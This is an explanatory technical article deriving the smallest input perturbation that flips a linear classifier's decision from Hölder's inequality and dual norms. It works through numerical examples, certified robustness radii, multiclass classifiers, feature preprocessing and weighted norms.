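# The smallest perturbation that flips a linear classifier: Hölder's inequality, dual norms and robustness certificates

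## Linear classifiers, perturbations and norms

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. The input x is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the count of each word in an email. The classifier has one weight per feature, which together form the vector w, and a constant b, called the bias. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds b to get the score, w·x + b. A positive score puts the input in one class and a negative score puts it in the other. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, two standard machine learning methods, both produce classifiers of this form but differ in how they choose w and b from training data.

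The size of the smallest input change that reverses a classifier's decision is a measure of the decision's robustness. If a tiny change is enough, measurement error or a person with an interest in the outcome could reverse the decision. For deep neural networks, this size is usually infeasible to compute exactly. Even checking whether a decision survives every change up to a stated size is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact size: the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of w, a measure of the size of w that depends on how the input change is measured. The proof uses a classical bound, Hölder's inequality.

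### The score and the decision boundary

Take a classifier with three features, each between 0 and 1, with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and bias b = −1.5. For the input x = (0.8, 0.9, 0.7) the score is 1.6 − 0.9 + 1.4 − 1.5 = 0.6, so the decision is positive.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. The equation w·x + b = 0 describes a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and in general a hyperplane, which is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The hyperplane divides the space into two halves, one for each class. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so moving x in the direction of w raises the score more than moving it the same straight-line distance in any other direction, and moving x at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

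Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the boundary and every decision unchanged, so the score alone does not measure distance from the boundary. The distance formula divides by the size of w to remove this arbitrary scale.

A perturbation is a vector δ added to the input, so that the classifier receives x + δ in place of x. Linearity makes its effect easy to compute:

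w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever x and b are. In the example, δ = (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) gives w·δ = −0.4 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.9, so the score drops from 0.6 to −0.3 and the decision flips. Each component of this δ has the opposite sign to its weight, so all three contributions lower the score. Reversing the sign of the last component makes the first and third contributions cancel, leaving w·δ = −0.1, which is too small to flip the decision.

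Random noise mostly cancels in this way, so testing a classifier with it reveals little about the worst case. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured the difference on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Perturbations designed to fool the classifier, with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly five times as large, made it misclassify 15.6% of them.

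The worst case for an input x is a minimal perturbation, meaning one of the smallest size that brings x to the decision boundary. On the boundary the score is zero and the decision is undefined, but any further step in the same direction, however short, reverses the original decision.

### Three ways to measure a change

Finding the perturbation of "least size" requires a measure of size, usually an l_p norm. *Convex Analysis and Nonsmooth Optimization* (Drusvyatskiy, 2020) defines the l_p norm of a vector δ as (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p) for finite p ≥ 1; for p = ∞, it is the largest |δ_i|. Most work on robustness uses p = 1, 2 or ∞. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, the l_2 norm is the straight-line length, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. The table gives these three norms for the perturbation from the example and for two simpler ones.

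| Norm | Calculation | (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| l_2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 0.17 |
| l_∞ | largest absolute change | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The perturbations (0.3, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) both have l_1 norm 0.3. Spreading a change over several features doesn't reduce its l_1 norm, so the most efficient way to move the score is to put the whole change on the feature with the most influence. In the l_∞ norm, the second perturbation is a third the size of the first. Once one feature has moved by 0.1, all the others can move by 0.1 without increasing the norm. The l_2 norm lies in between. It is smaller for the second perturbation because squaring gives large changes more weight, but changing each additional feature still increases it.

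*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes the resulting perturbations in the same way. With p = ∞ they are small and touch every feature, with p = 1 they are sparse and may alter only one feature, and with p = 2 they are more spread out than with p = 1 but still localized. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) reports the same pattern in a deep network, the 19-layer image classifier VGG-19. The estimated minimal perturbations were spread over all pixels for large p and confined to a few pixels for p near 1.

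The right norm depends on what might disturb the input. A few faulty pixels make a small perturbation in l_1, while rounding makes a small one in l_∞. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for l_∞ on the basis of rounding. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation smaller than that in every pixel. The paper also tests a larger perturbation of this type on a linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, each in the harmful direction, raised the error rate to 99%. A shift of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits.

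The ball of radius r around x is the set of all points x + δ for which δ has norm at most r, and its shape depends on the norm. In the plane, the l_1 ball of radius 1 around the origin is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the l_2 ball is a disc, and the l_∞ ball is an upright square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so a radius has a definite meaning only when its norm is given. A guarantee that the decision stays the same within radius 0.1 is strongest in l_∞ and weakest in l_1, because the l_∞ ball covers the largest set of inputs and the l_1 ball the smallest.

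If a ball of one of these shapes, centred at x, grows until it first touches the hyperplane, its radius is then the size of the minimal perturbation, and the step from x to the point of contact is the perturbation itself. For the l_2 norm this step is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so Chan (2020), in *ECE595 / STAT598*, a machine learning course at Purdue University, presents the attack as a projection of x onto the boundary.

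A growing square usually first touches a slanted line at a corner, where both features have changed by the same amount. A growing diamond also usually touches at a corner, where only one feature has changed. Sometimes a whole side of the square or diamond meets the line at once, and several perturbations then share the same smallest size.

### Certified radius, lower bound and upper bound

A certified radius at x is a number r for which it has been proven that no perturbation of norm less than r changes the classifier's decision. Researchers wanted such proofs because Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, had shown that accurate classifiers misclassify some inputs after barely noticeable changes. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues recount that the defences that followed usually withstood the attacks known at the time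 but failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. Testing against known attacks therefore could not show that a classifier was safe.

A certified radius guarantees only that the classifier's decision stays the same throughout the ball, so if the decision is wrong at x, it is wrong everywhere else in the ball too. Some definitions also require the decision to be correct. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) measures the radius against the true label, so the radius is zero for any input the model misclassifies. Brau and colleagues point out that a linear classifier is trivially certifiable, because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has a closed-form formula, but may still be fragile if those distances are tiny.

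A certified radius is sound if it never exceeds the size of the minimal perturbation, and exact if it equals that size. Much of the literature uses "complete" for a closely related property. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) call a radius complete when every larger ball contains an input with a different decision. They count linear classifiers among the few cases with sound and complete radii, at least in exact arithmetic. Most methods for neural networks aim only for soundness and return a radius that may be much smaller than the minimal perturbation.

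The three-feature example shows that a radius can be sound without being exact. Each of the three weights is at most 2 in absolute value, so if each feature changes by less than 0.1, the score changes by less than 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. The score started at 0.6, so it remains positive, and 0.1 is a sound certified radius in the l_∞ norm. The exact radius is larger, because the calculation uses 2 for the absolute value of the second weight, which is 1.

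An attack gives an upper bound on the norm of the smallest perturbation that flips the decision. The perturbation (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) flips it and has l_∞ norm 0.2, so the minimal norm is at most 0.2. Scaling this perturbation by two thirds brings the score exactly to zero and lowers the upper bound to about 0.133. Since the lower bound is 0.1, the minimal norm lies between 0.1 and about 0.133.

One working perturbation is enough to prove an upper bound, and anyone can check it by computing a single score. A lower bound has to cover all of the infinitely many perturbations in the ball, including those that no known attack would find. Hein and Andriushchenko stress that such a guarantee holds whatever causes the change, whether an attacker, noise or a failing sensor. A failed attack proves neither bound, because it doesn't find a working perturbation or rule one out.

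The same asymmetry appears when we evaluate a classifier on a test set. If an attack within some radius succeeds on 30% of the inputs, then at most 70% can be robust at that radius, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains. The share of inputs with a proof of robustness at that radius is a lower limit on the robust share, and for neural networks the two limits often differ. For a linear classifier they are equal, because Hölder's inequality gives the best possible lower bound on the size of a perturbation that flips the classification, and the case of equality gives a perturbation of exactly that size.

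## Deriving the smallest perturbation

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and it can reverse the decision only if this change is large enough to cancel the whole score. We therefore need to know how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score. We first derive a bound that holds for every perturbation of that size, then give one that reaches it.

From here on, the example is a classifier with weights w = (4, −2, 1) and bias b = 1, at the input x = (0.5, 0.5, 1). Its score is 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Unlike the earlier weights (2, −1, 2), these all differ in absolute value, so the minimal perturbation is unique in every l_p norm.

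### The dual norm

The dual norm of w, usually written ||w||_*, is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ of norm at most 1.

In the l_∞ norm, each feature can move independently by up to 1. The best δ is (1, −1, 1), which matches the sign of every weight and gives w·δ = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. In the l_1 norm, the absolute changes can add up to at most 1. A unit of change gains 4 on the first feature, 2 on the second and 1 on the third, so all of it should go on the first, and the dual norm is 4. In the l_2 norm, the best δ points along w, and the dual norm is the length of w, √21 ≈ 4.58.

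A perturbation of norm r is r times a perturbation of norm 1, so it can raise the score by at most r||w||_*. Reversing δ reverses the sign of w·δ, so the same limit applies to lowering the score. For every δ, then,

|w·δ| ≤ ||w||_* ||δ||

If the score s is positive, the lowest score anywhere in the ball of radius r around x is s − r||w||_*. In the example, with l_∞ radius 0.2, it is 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.6. The same step works in regression, where a linear model predicts a number y. The largest absolute error under input changes of norm at most r is the original absolute error plus r times the dual norm of the weights. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) builds on this closed form.

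### Hölder's inequality

The dual norm is a maximum over infinitely many perturbations. For an l_p norm, Hölder's inequality gives a formula for that maximum.

Two exponents p and q are conjugate if 1/p + 1/q = 1, which is the same as q = p/(p − 1). The exponent 2 is its own conjugate, 3 goes with 3/2, and 1 goes with ∞ if 1/∞ counts as zero. Hölder's inequality states that for conjugate exponents and any two vectors of the same finite length,

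|w·δ| ≤ ||w||_q ||δ||_p

For p = 2 this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The cases p = ∞ and p = 1 need only one line each. In both, |w·δ| is at most Σ|w_i||δ_i|, because terms of opposite sign can only cancel. For p = ∞, replace every |δ_i| in this sum by the largest of them:

Σ|w_i||δ_i| ≤ (max|δ_i|) Σ|w_i| = ||δ||_∞ ||w||_1

For p = 1, replace every |w_i| by the largest of them instead:

Σ|w_i||δ_i| ≤ (max|w_i|) Σ|δ_i| = ||w||_∞ ||δ||_1

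For values of p in between, the proof uses Young's inequality, a statement about two numbers. If a and b are non-negative and 1 < p < ∞, then

ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q

When p = q = 2, this rearranges to (a − b)² ≥ 0. For other exponents, it follows from the shape of the logarithm. If a or b is zero, the left side is zero and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, note that 1/p and 1/q are positive and add up to 1, so the right side is a weighted average of a^p and b^q. The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms:

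ln(a^p/p + b^q/q) ≥ (1/p) ln(a^p) + (1/q) ln(b^q) = ln a + ln b = ln(ab)

Taking exponentials gives Young's inequality. The two sides are equal only if a^p = b^q, because the logarithm is strictly concave.

To get from numbers to vectors, first rescale both vectors to norm 1. If w or δ is zero, both sides of Hölder's inequality are zero. Otherwise set a_i = |δ_i|/||δ||_p and b_i = |w_i|/||w||_q, so that Σa_i^p = 1 and Σb_i^q = 1. Apply Young's inequality to each pair and add up the results:

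Σa_i b_i ≤ (1/p) Σa_i^p + (1/q) Σb_i^q = 1/p + 1/q = 1

Multiplying through by ||w||_q ||δ||_p gives Σ|w_i||δ_i| ≤ ||w||_q ||δ||_p, and |w·δ| is no larger than the left side. This completes the proof.

The exponents have to be conjugate for the bound to be both true and tight. If w and δ are both vectors of n ones, then w·δ = n, while ||w||_q ||δ||_p = n^(1/p + 1/q). With p = q = 3, the bound would be n ≤ n^(2/3), which is false for n = 2. When 1/p + 1/q is greater than 1, the inequality is true but usually loose. In the running example, using the l_1 norm for both vectors gives |w·δ| ≤ 7||δ||_1, although the smallest valid constant is 4. A certified radius based on the 7 would be sound but not exact.

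### When the two sides are equal

Whether the bound is tight depends on when equality holds in Hölder's inequality. De Boor's lecture notes *The (continuous) dual* (2002) give the equality case for finite vectors. It follows from the proof above, in which two steps can make the inequality strict: the cancellation of terms with opposite signs, and Young's inequality.

For w·δ to equal ||w||_q ||δ||_p, every non-zero term w_i δ_i must therefore be positive. For 1 < p < ∞, Young's inequality must also hold with equality in every component, so |δ_i|^p must be the same multiple of |w_i|^q for every i. For p = ∞, every feature with a non-zero weight must move by exactly ||δ||_∞, while a feature with zero weight can move by any amount up to that. For p = 1, only features with the largest absolute weight may move.

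For every w, some non-zero δ meets these conditions, so the bound is the actual maximum and the dual norm of the l_p norm is the l_q norm. This agrees with the three values found by hand, since 7, √21 and 4 are the l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms of w.

### The distance formula

Let s = w·x + b be the score, and suppose that w is not zero. The smallest perturbation that brings x to the decision boundary has l_p norm

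|s| / ||w||_q

The first half of the proof shows that nothing smaller works. The perturbed input is on the boundary when s + w·δ = 0, which means w·δ = −s. Hölder's inequality then gives

|s| = |w·δ| ≤ ||w||_q ||δ||_p

and dividing by ||w||_q gives ||δ||_p ≥ |s|/||w||_q. A perturbation that goes past the boundary has |w·δ| > |s|, so it obeys the same bound. This half alone is enough to make |s|/||w||_q a sound certified radius.

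The second half constructs a perturbation of exactly this size. Take 1 < p < ∞ first. The equality case requires |δ_i|^p to be proportional to |w_i|^q, so |δ_i| must be proportional to |w_i|^(q/p). Multiplying 1/p = 1 − 1/q by q gives q/p = q − 1. To lower a positive score, each change must also have the opposite sign to its weight. This leaves only a single number t to find:

δ_i = −t sign(w_i)|w_i|^(q−1)

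Here sign(w_i) is 1, −1 or 0, according to whether w_i is positive, negative or zero. Since w_i sign(w_i) = |w_i|, the change in the score is w·δ = −t Σ|w_i|^q = −t||w||_q^q. Setting this equal to −s gives t = s/||w||_q^q, and so

δ_i = −(s/||w||_q^q) sign(w_i)|w_i|^(q−1)

If s is negative, the same formula raises the score to zero, because s carries its own sign.

It remains to check the norm. Conjugate exponents satisfy (q − 1)p = q, so

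||δ||_p^p = |t|^p Σ|w_i|^((q−1)p) = |t|^p ||w||_q^q

Taking the p-th root gives ||δ||_p = |t| ||w||_q^(q/p) = |t| ||w||_q^(q−1). Substituting |t| = |s|/||w||_q^q gives ||δ||_p = |s|/||w||_q, which equals the lower bound from the first half, so δ has the smallest possible norm.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derive the same direction by finding the perturbation of norm 1 that increases a linear function most. They note that an earlier paper stated the expression without deriving it. Their linear function approximates a neural network's loss near an input, and the direction gives the next step of an attack that proceeds in many small steps.

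### The three common norms

For p = ∞ and p = 1, the equality conditions give the minimal perturbation directly.

With p = ∞, every feature moves by the same amount, |s|/||w||_1, in the direction that brings the score towards zero:

δ_i = −(s/||w||_1) sign(w_i)

In the example, the amount is 3/7 ≈ 0.429 and δ = (−3/7, 3/7, −3/7). The score changes by −12/7 − 6/7 − 3/7 = −3, so the new score is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation of this form on handwritten 3s and 7s. Its version for neural networks is the fast gradient sign method.

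With p = 2, the exponent q − 1 is 1, so the perturbation is a multiple of w:

δ = −(s/||w||_2²) w

Here ||w||_2² = 16 + 4 + 1 = 21, so δ = −w/7 = (−4/7, 2/7, −1/7). The change in the score is −16/7 − 4/7 − 1/7 = −3. The vector δ is the perpendicular step to the hyperplane, and its length, √21/7 = 3/√21 ≈ 0.655, is the usual point-to-plane distance |s|/||w||_2.

With p = 1, only the feature with the largest absolute weight changes. If this is feature k, then δ_k = −s/w_k and every other component is zero. In the example, k = 1 and δ = (−0.75, 0, 0), which has norm 3/4 and changes the score by 4 × (−0.75) = −3. The first feature becomes −0.25, so this perturbation is not allowed if features must stay between 0 and 1. Such limits require a different calculation.

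For p between 2 and ∞, the smallest perturbation is between a multiple of w (p = 2) and an equal-sized change to every feature (p = ∞). For p = 3, the conjugate exponent is q = 3/2, and each change is proportional to the square root of the absolute weight. The sum ||w||_q^q is 4^1.5 + 2^1.5 + 1 ≈ 8 + 2.828 + 1 = 11.828, so t ≈ 3/11.828 ≈ 0.2536. Multiplying t by the square roots 2, 1.414 and 1, with signs chosen as before, gives δ ≈ (−0.507, 0.359, −0.254). The three contributions to the score are about −2.029, −0.717 and −0.254, totaling −3. The dual norm is 11.828^(2/3) ≈ 5.191, so the l_3 norm of δ is 3/5.191 ≈ 0.578.

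All four perturbations bring the score to exactly zero. The table measures each of them in all four norms.

| Minimal perturbation for | δ | l_1 norm | l_2 norm | l_3 norm | l_∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | (−0.75, 0, 0) | **0.750** | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| l_2 | (−0.571, 0.286, −0.143) | 1.000 | **0.655** | 0.597 | 0.571 |
| l_3 | (−0.507, 0.359, −0.254) | 1.120 | 0.671 | **0.578** | 0.507 |
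| l_∞ | (−0.429, 0.429, −0.429) | 1.286 | 0.742 | 0.618 | **0.429** |

The smallest entry in each column, in bold, is for the perturbation designed for that norm. The l_∞ solution is about 71% larger than necessary in the l_1 norm, and the l_1 solution is 75% larger than necessary in the l_∞ norm.

The pattern across the rows follows from the exponent q − 1. As p grows towards ∞, q − 1 shrinks to zero and |w_i|^(q−1) approaches 1 for every non-zero weight, so the changes to those coordinates become equal in size. As p falls towards 1, q − 1 grows without limit and the change concentrates on the coordinate with the largest weight. At p = 1.5, for example, q − 1 is 2 and the three changes are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1.

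### Ties, zero weights and the last step over the boundary

For 1 < p < ∞, the minimal perturbation is unique, because the equality conditions determine every component of δ once the score is known. For p = 1 and p = ∞, there can be several minimal perturbations.

In the l_1 norm this happens when two or more weights tie for the largest absolute value, as in the earlier classifier with w = (2, −1, 2) and score 0.6. Its l_1 distance to the boundary is 0.6/2 = 0.3. The perturbations (−0.3, 0, 0), (0, 0, −0.3) and (−0.15, 0, −0.15) all have l_1 norm 0.3 and reach the boundary, as does any other way of dividing a total decrease of 0.3 between the first and third features. Roth and colleagues divide the change equally among the tied features and note that any other division works as well.

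In the l_∞ norm, ties occur when a weight is zero. Suppose the third weight in the running example were 0 instead of 1. The score would be 2 and the l_∞ distance would be 2/6 = 1/3. The first two features would have to move by exactly 1/3, but the third could move by any amount from −1/3 to 1/3 without affecting the score or the perturbation's norm.

The formula also gives the exact l_∞ distance for the earlier classifier, 0.6/5 = 0.12, which had only been bounded between 0.1 and about 0.133. The upper bound came from a perturbation that is a multiple of w, so it is the smallest in the l_2 norm, with length 0.2, but not in the l_∞ norm.

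If every weight is zero, the formula would divide by zero, and the score is b for every input. If b is nonzero, there is no boundary and no perturbation can change the decision, so every radius is certified. If b is zero too, the classifier assigns no class to any input.

A minimal perturbation δ only reaches the boundary. For any ε > 0, the perturbation (1 + ε)δ strictly reverses the decision, changing the score from s to −εs. In the example, enlarging the l_∞ perturbation by 1% gives a score of −0.03. The norm of a strict flip can therefore be arbitrarily close to |s|/||w||_q but is always greater. This doesn't affect the certified radius, which concerns only perturbations of norm less than r.

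### Any norm

Nothing in the two-part argument depends on the l_p norms except the name of the dual norm. For any norm on vectors of finite length, the distance from x to the boundary is |s|/||w||_*. To find a minimal perturbation, take a vector u of norm 1 with w·u = ||w||_*, which exists because the unit ball is closed and bounded, and set

δ = −(s/||w||_*) u

Then w·δ = −s, and the norm of δ is |s|/||w||_*. When s is not zero, every minimal perturbation has this form, so there is exactly one for each choice of u. The number of minimal perturbations therefore depends on w and the norm, but not on x.

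As an example outside the l_p family, let the size of δ be the larger of |δ_1| + |δ_2| and |δ_3|. The first two features then share one limit and the third has its own. For a perturbation of size 1, the first two features together can contribute at most max(|w_1|, |w_2|) = 4 to w·δ and the third at most |w_3| = 1, so the dual norm is 5. The distance to the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6, and δ = (−0.6, 0, −0.6) reaches it, since w·δ = −2.4 − 0.6 = −3.

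Some measures of change are asymmetric. If raising a feature is easier than lowering it, for example, δ and −δ should have different sizes. *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* (2010) extends the distance formula to such measures. The distance then depends on which side of the hyperplane x is on, because inputs on the two sides have to move in opposite directions to reach it.

With finitely many features, the hyperplane always contains a nearest point. In infinite-dimensional spaces, the distance formula still holds for continuous linear functions, but a nearest point may not exist. One example is the space of sequences that tend to zero, with the largest absolute entry as the norm and weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the first n entries of δ are 1 and the rest are 0, w·δ approaches 1 as n grows, so the dual norm is 1. Reaching 1 would require every entry to equal 1, and that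 sequence doesn't tend to zero. Cobzaş (2002) proves in *Phelps Type Duality Results in Best Approximation* that if some u reaches the dual norm, every point has a nearest point on the hyperplane; otherwise, no point off the hyperplane has one.

### Where the formula comes from

Leonard James Rogers found Hölder's inequality first, in a slightly different form, in 1888. Otto Hölder drew on Rogers's work and gave another proof in 1889 as part of a study of convex and concave functions.

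The distance formula is standard in functional analysis, which treats functions as points in a space with a norm, but it has no settled name. Cobzaş calls it well known, *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* calls it the "Arzelá formula", and de Boor presents it under the heading "a useful formula". De Boor uses it to bound the errors of numerical methods. The error of a rule for approximating integrals is a linear function of the integrand, and it is zero for every integrand that the rule integrates exactly. The error for any other integrand is therefore at most the dual norm of that linear function times the distance to the nearest integrand with zero error.

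Olvi Mangasarian brought the formula to linear classification. The problem in Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, a technical report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was to separate two sets of points that no plane separates perfectly. The report chooses the plane that minimises the total distance to it from the points on the wrong side. Earlier methods had minimised substitutes for this distance. Mangasarian used an explicit formula for the projection of a point onto a plane in an arbitrary norm, meaning the nearest point on the plane. In the notation used here, the projection is

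x + δ = x − ((w·x + b)/||w||_*) u

The journal version, *Arbitrary-norm separating plane* (1999), appeared in *Operations Research Letters*.

Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004) write in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* that Mangasarian appears to have been the first to establish and use such formulas explicitly in linear discrimination. They add that the formulas were already known in other fields, and cite a 1997 article by E. Melachrinoudis as an example.

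The dual norm also determines how hard Mangasarian's problem is. Rescaling w and b doesn't move the plane, so we can require ||w||_* = 1, which removes the denominator from the distance formula. If we measure distance in the l_1 norm, the dual norm is l_∞, and the vectors w with ||w||_∞ = 1 form the surface of an n-dimensional cube, which has 2n flat faces. On each face the problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Solving all 2n programs and keeping the best answer gives the optimal plane. For every other l_p norm, Mangasarian found that a related decision problem is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from choosing the plane, since the distance from a point to a known plane is easy to compute in all these norms.

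Neural network researchers later rederived the formula. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) replaces a network near an input with its linear approximation and computes the distance to the point where two classes tie. In the formula, s becomes the difference between the two class scores, and w becomes the difference between their gradients. The paper credits Huang and colleagues (2015) with deriving the formula independently, for training networks on perturbed inputs. The calculation is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a deep network, for which the paper describes the exact distance as intractable to compute.

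## Computing it for a real classifier: several classes, rescaled features and input limits

The formula |s|/||w||_q assumes that there are two classes, that the weights apply to the features as measured, and that a feature can take any value. A typical classifier of handwritten digits violates all three assumptions because it has ten classes, its software rescales the pixels before applying the weights, and pixel values are limited to a fixed range. Each complication can be handled exactly with little computation.

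### Several classes

A linear classifier with several classes has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and it picks the class with the largest score w_k·x + b_k. If c is the predicted class, its score gap over a rival j is

g_j = (w_c − w_j)·x + (b_c − b_j)

This gap is itself the score of a two-class linear classifier with weights w_c − w_j. It is zero where c and j tie, so the distance from x to the tie is g_j/||w_c − w_j||_q. The decision can change as soon as any rival catches up, so the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these:

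min over j ≠ c of g_j / ||w_c − w_j||_q

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes this geometrically. The inputs assigned to class c form a polyhedron. On each face, c ties with one rival class, and the minimal perturbation is the step from x to the nearest face. The two-class formula gives this step, with s = g_j and w = w_c − w_j, where j is the rival on that face. No other class can score higher than c before the step ends, because every other tie is at least as far from x.

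For a more distant rival j, the formula gives only a lower bound on the size of the change needed to make the classifier output j, because a third class may already outscore both c and j at the nearest point where they tie.

The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction may not lead to the class with the second-highest score. For example, a classifier with no biases might have three classes with weights A = (2, 2), B = (1.9, 1.9) and C = (−1, 3). At x = (1, 1) the scores are 4, 3.8 and 2, so the prediction is A.

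| Rival | Score gap | Difference of weights | l_1 norm of the difference | l_∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | (3, −1) | 4 | 0.5 |

Class C has a gap ten times as large as B's but is half as far away. The weights of A and B are almost the same, so a change that lowers A's score lowers B's by nearly as much. The perturbation (−0.5, 0.5) leaves A's score at 4 and raises C's from 2 to 4. If these were the scores of a multinomial logistic regression, which converts scores to probabilities, A would have a probability of about 51%, B 42% and C 7%. Checking only the runner-up, B, would give a radius of 1, twice the correct value.

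A shortcut is to compute one norm per class and add two of them, instead of computing a norm for each pair. By the triangle inequality, ||w_c − w_j||_q ≤ ||w_c||_q + ||w_j||_q, so dividing by the sum never overstates the radius, but the result is loose. For C it is 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25, half the true distance. For B it is 0.2/(4 + 3.8) ≈ 0.026. The certified radius is the minimum over rivals, so it drops to 0.026, about a twentieth of the true 0.5.

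The sum is loose because it includes whatever the classes' weights have in common. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the scores equally and changes no decision, but it changes the individual norms. Subtracting A's weights from all three classes gives (0, 0), (−0.1, −0.1) and (−3, 1), and the shortcut is then exact. Hein and Andriushchenko use differences between classes for the same reason, both for linear classifiers and in their guarantee for nonlinear ones, where gradients replace weights.

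### Undoing the preprocessing

Many training programs standardise the features first. They subtract each feature's mean μ_i over the training data and divide by its standard deviation σ_i, so the trained weights v apply to z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i. Writing the score in terms of x shows the weights on the original features:

v·z + a = Σ(v_i/σ_i) x_i + (a − Σ v_i μ_i/σ_i)

If v_i is the trained weight on standardized feature i and σ_i is that feature's standard deviation, the weight on the original feature is w_i = v_i/σ_i. The means only affect the bias. The radius in the original units is therefore computed with the dual norm of w.

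Suppose the running example's weights (4, −2, 1) came from a classifier trained on standardised features, with standard deviations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The trained weights would be (0.4, −0.4, 0.5), with l_1 norm 1.3. Dividing the score of 3 by this norm gives an l_∞ radius of 2.31 in standardised units, while the radius in original units is 3/7 ≈ 0.429. Reporting 2.31 as the radius in original units would overstate the classifier's robustness more than fivefold. For perturbations measured in the l_1 norm, the same mistake would also lead to changing the wrong feature, because the third trained weight is the largest but the first feature has the most influence per original unit.

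The same step handles any preprocessing of the form z = Mx + m, where M is a matrix and m a vector. The weights on the original features are Mᵀv. For example, image software often divides pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255, so a radius of 0.1 on the rescaled inputs is 25.5 brightness levels. Taking logarithms or dividing word counts by document length makes the score nonlinear in the original input, so the distance formula doesn't apply.

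### Weighted norms and correlated features

The figure of 2.31 is still a correct distance if we measure each feature's change in standard deviations and take the largest. This is often more sensible than using the raw change. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) argue that a uniform limit suits images but not malware detection, credit decisions or spam filtering. A credit applicant's age, income and number of dependents have different scales and depend on one another, and some features can't change at all.

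They replace ||δ||_p with ||Ωδ||_p, where Ω is a matrix that encodes how hard each change is. If Ω is invertible, its dual norm follows from a substitution. Let η = Ωδ, so that η ranges over the ordinary l_p ball. Then

w·δ = w·(Ω⁻¹η) = (Ω⁻ᵀw)·η

where Ω⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The largest value of the right side is ||Ω⁻ᵀw||_q, so the distance to the boundary is |s|/||Ω⁻ᵀw||_q. The certificates of Erdemir and colleagues for neural networks contain the same kind of term, written with Ω⁻¹, which is correct when Ω is symmetric.

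When Ω is diagonal with positive entries ω_i, the norm multiplies each change by ω_i and the dual norm divides each weight by ω_i. Setting ω_i = 1/σ_i turns the running example's weights back into (0.4, −0.4, 0.5) and gives the distance 2.31. A feature that can't change has ω_i = ∞, so its weight drops out of the dual norm. If the first feature of the running example is fixed, the l_∞ distance rises from 3/7 to 3/(2 + 1) = 1.

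Weights can also apply to whole groups of features. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, give the dual of a weighted norm that is computed first within each group and then across groups. The dual uses the conjugate exponent at each stage and the inverse of each weight. The groups are meant for features that act together, such as genes in one pathway or the 0/1 columns that encode one categorical variable. Suppose the first two features of the running example form one group, the third is on its own, and the size of δ is the larger of the two groups' l_2 norms. The dual norm is then the sum of the groups' l_2 norms, √20 + 1 ≈ 5.47, and the distance is about 0.548.

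For correlated features, a common choice is the Mahalanobis norm √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. A change is small in this norm if it follows the way the features usually vary together. The dual norm is √(wᵀΣw), and the minimal perturbation is

δ = −(s/(wᵀΣw)) Σw

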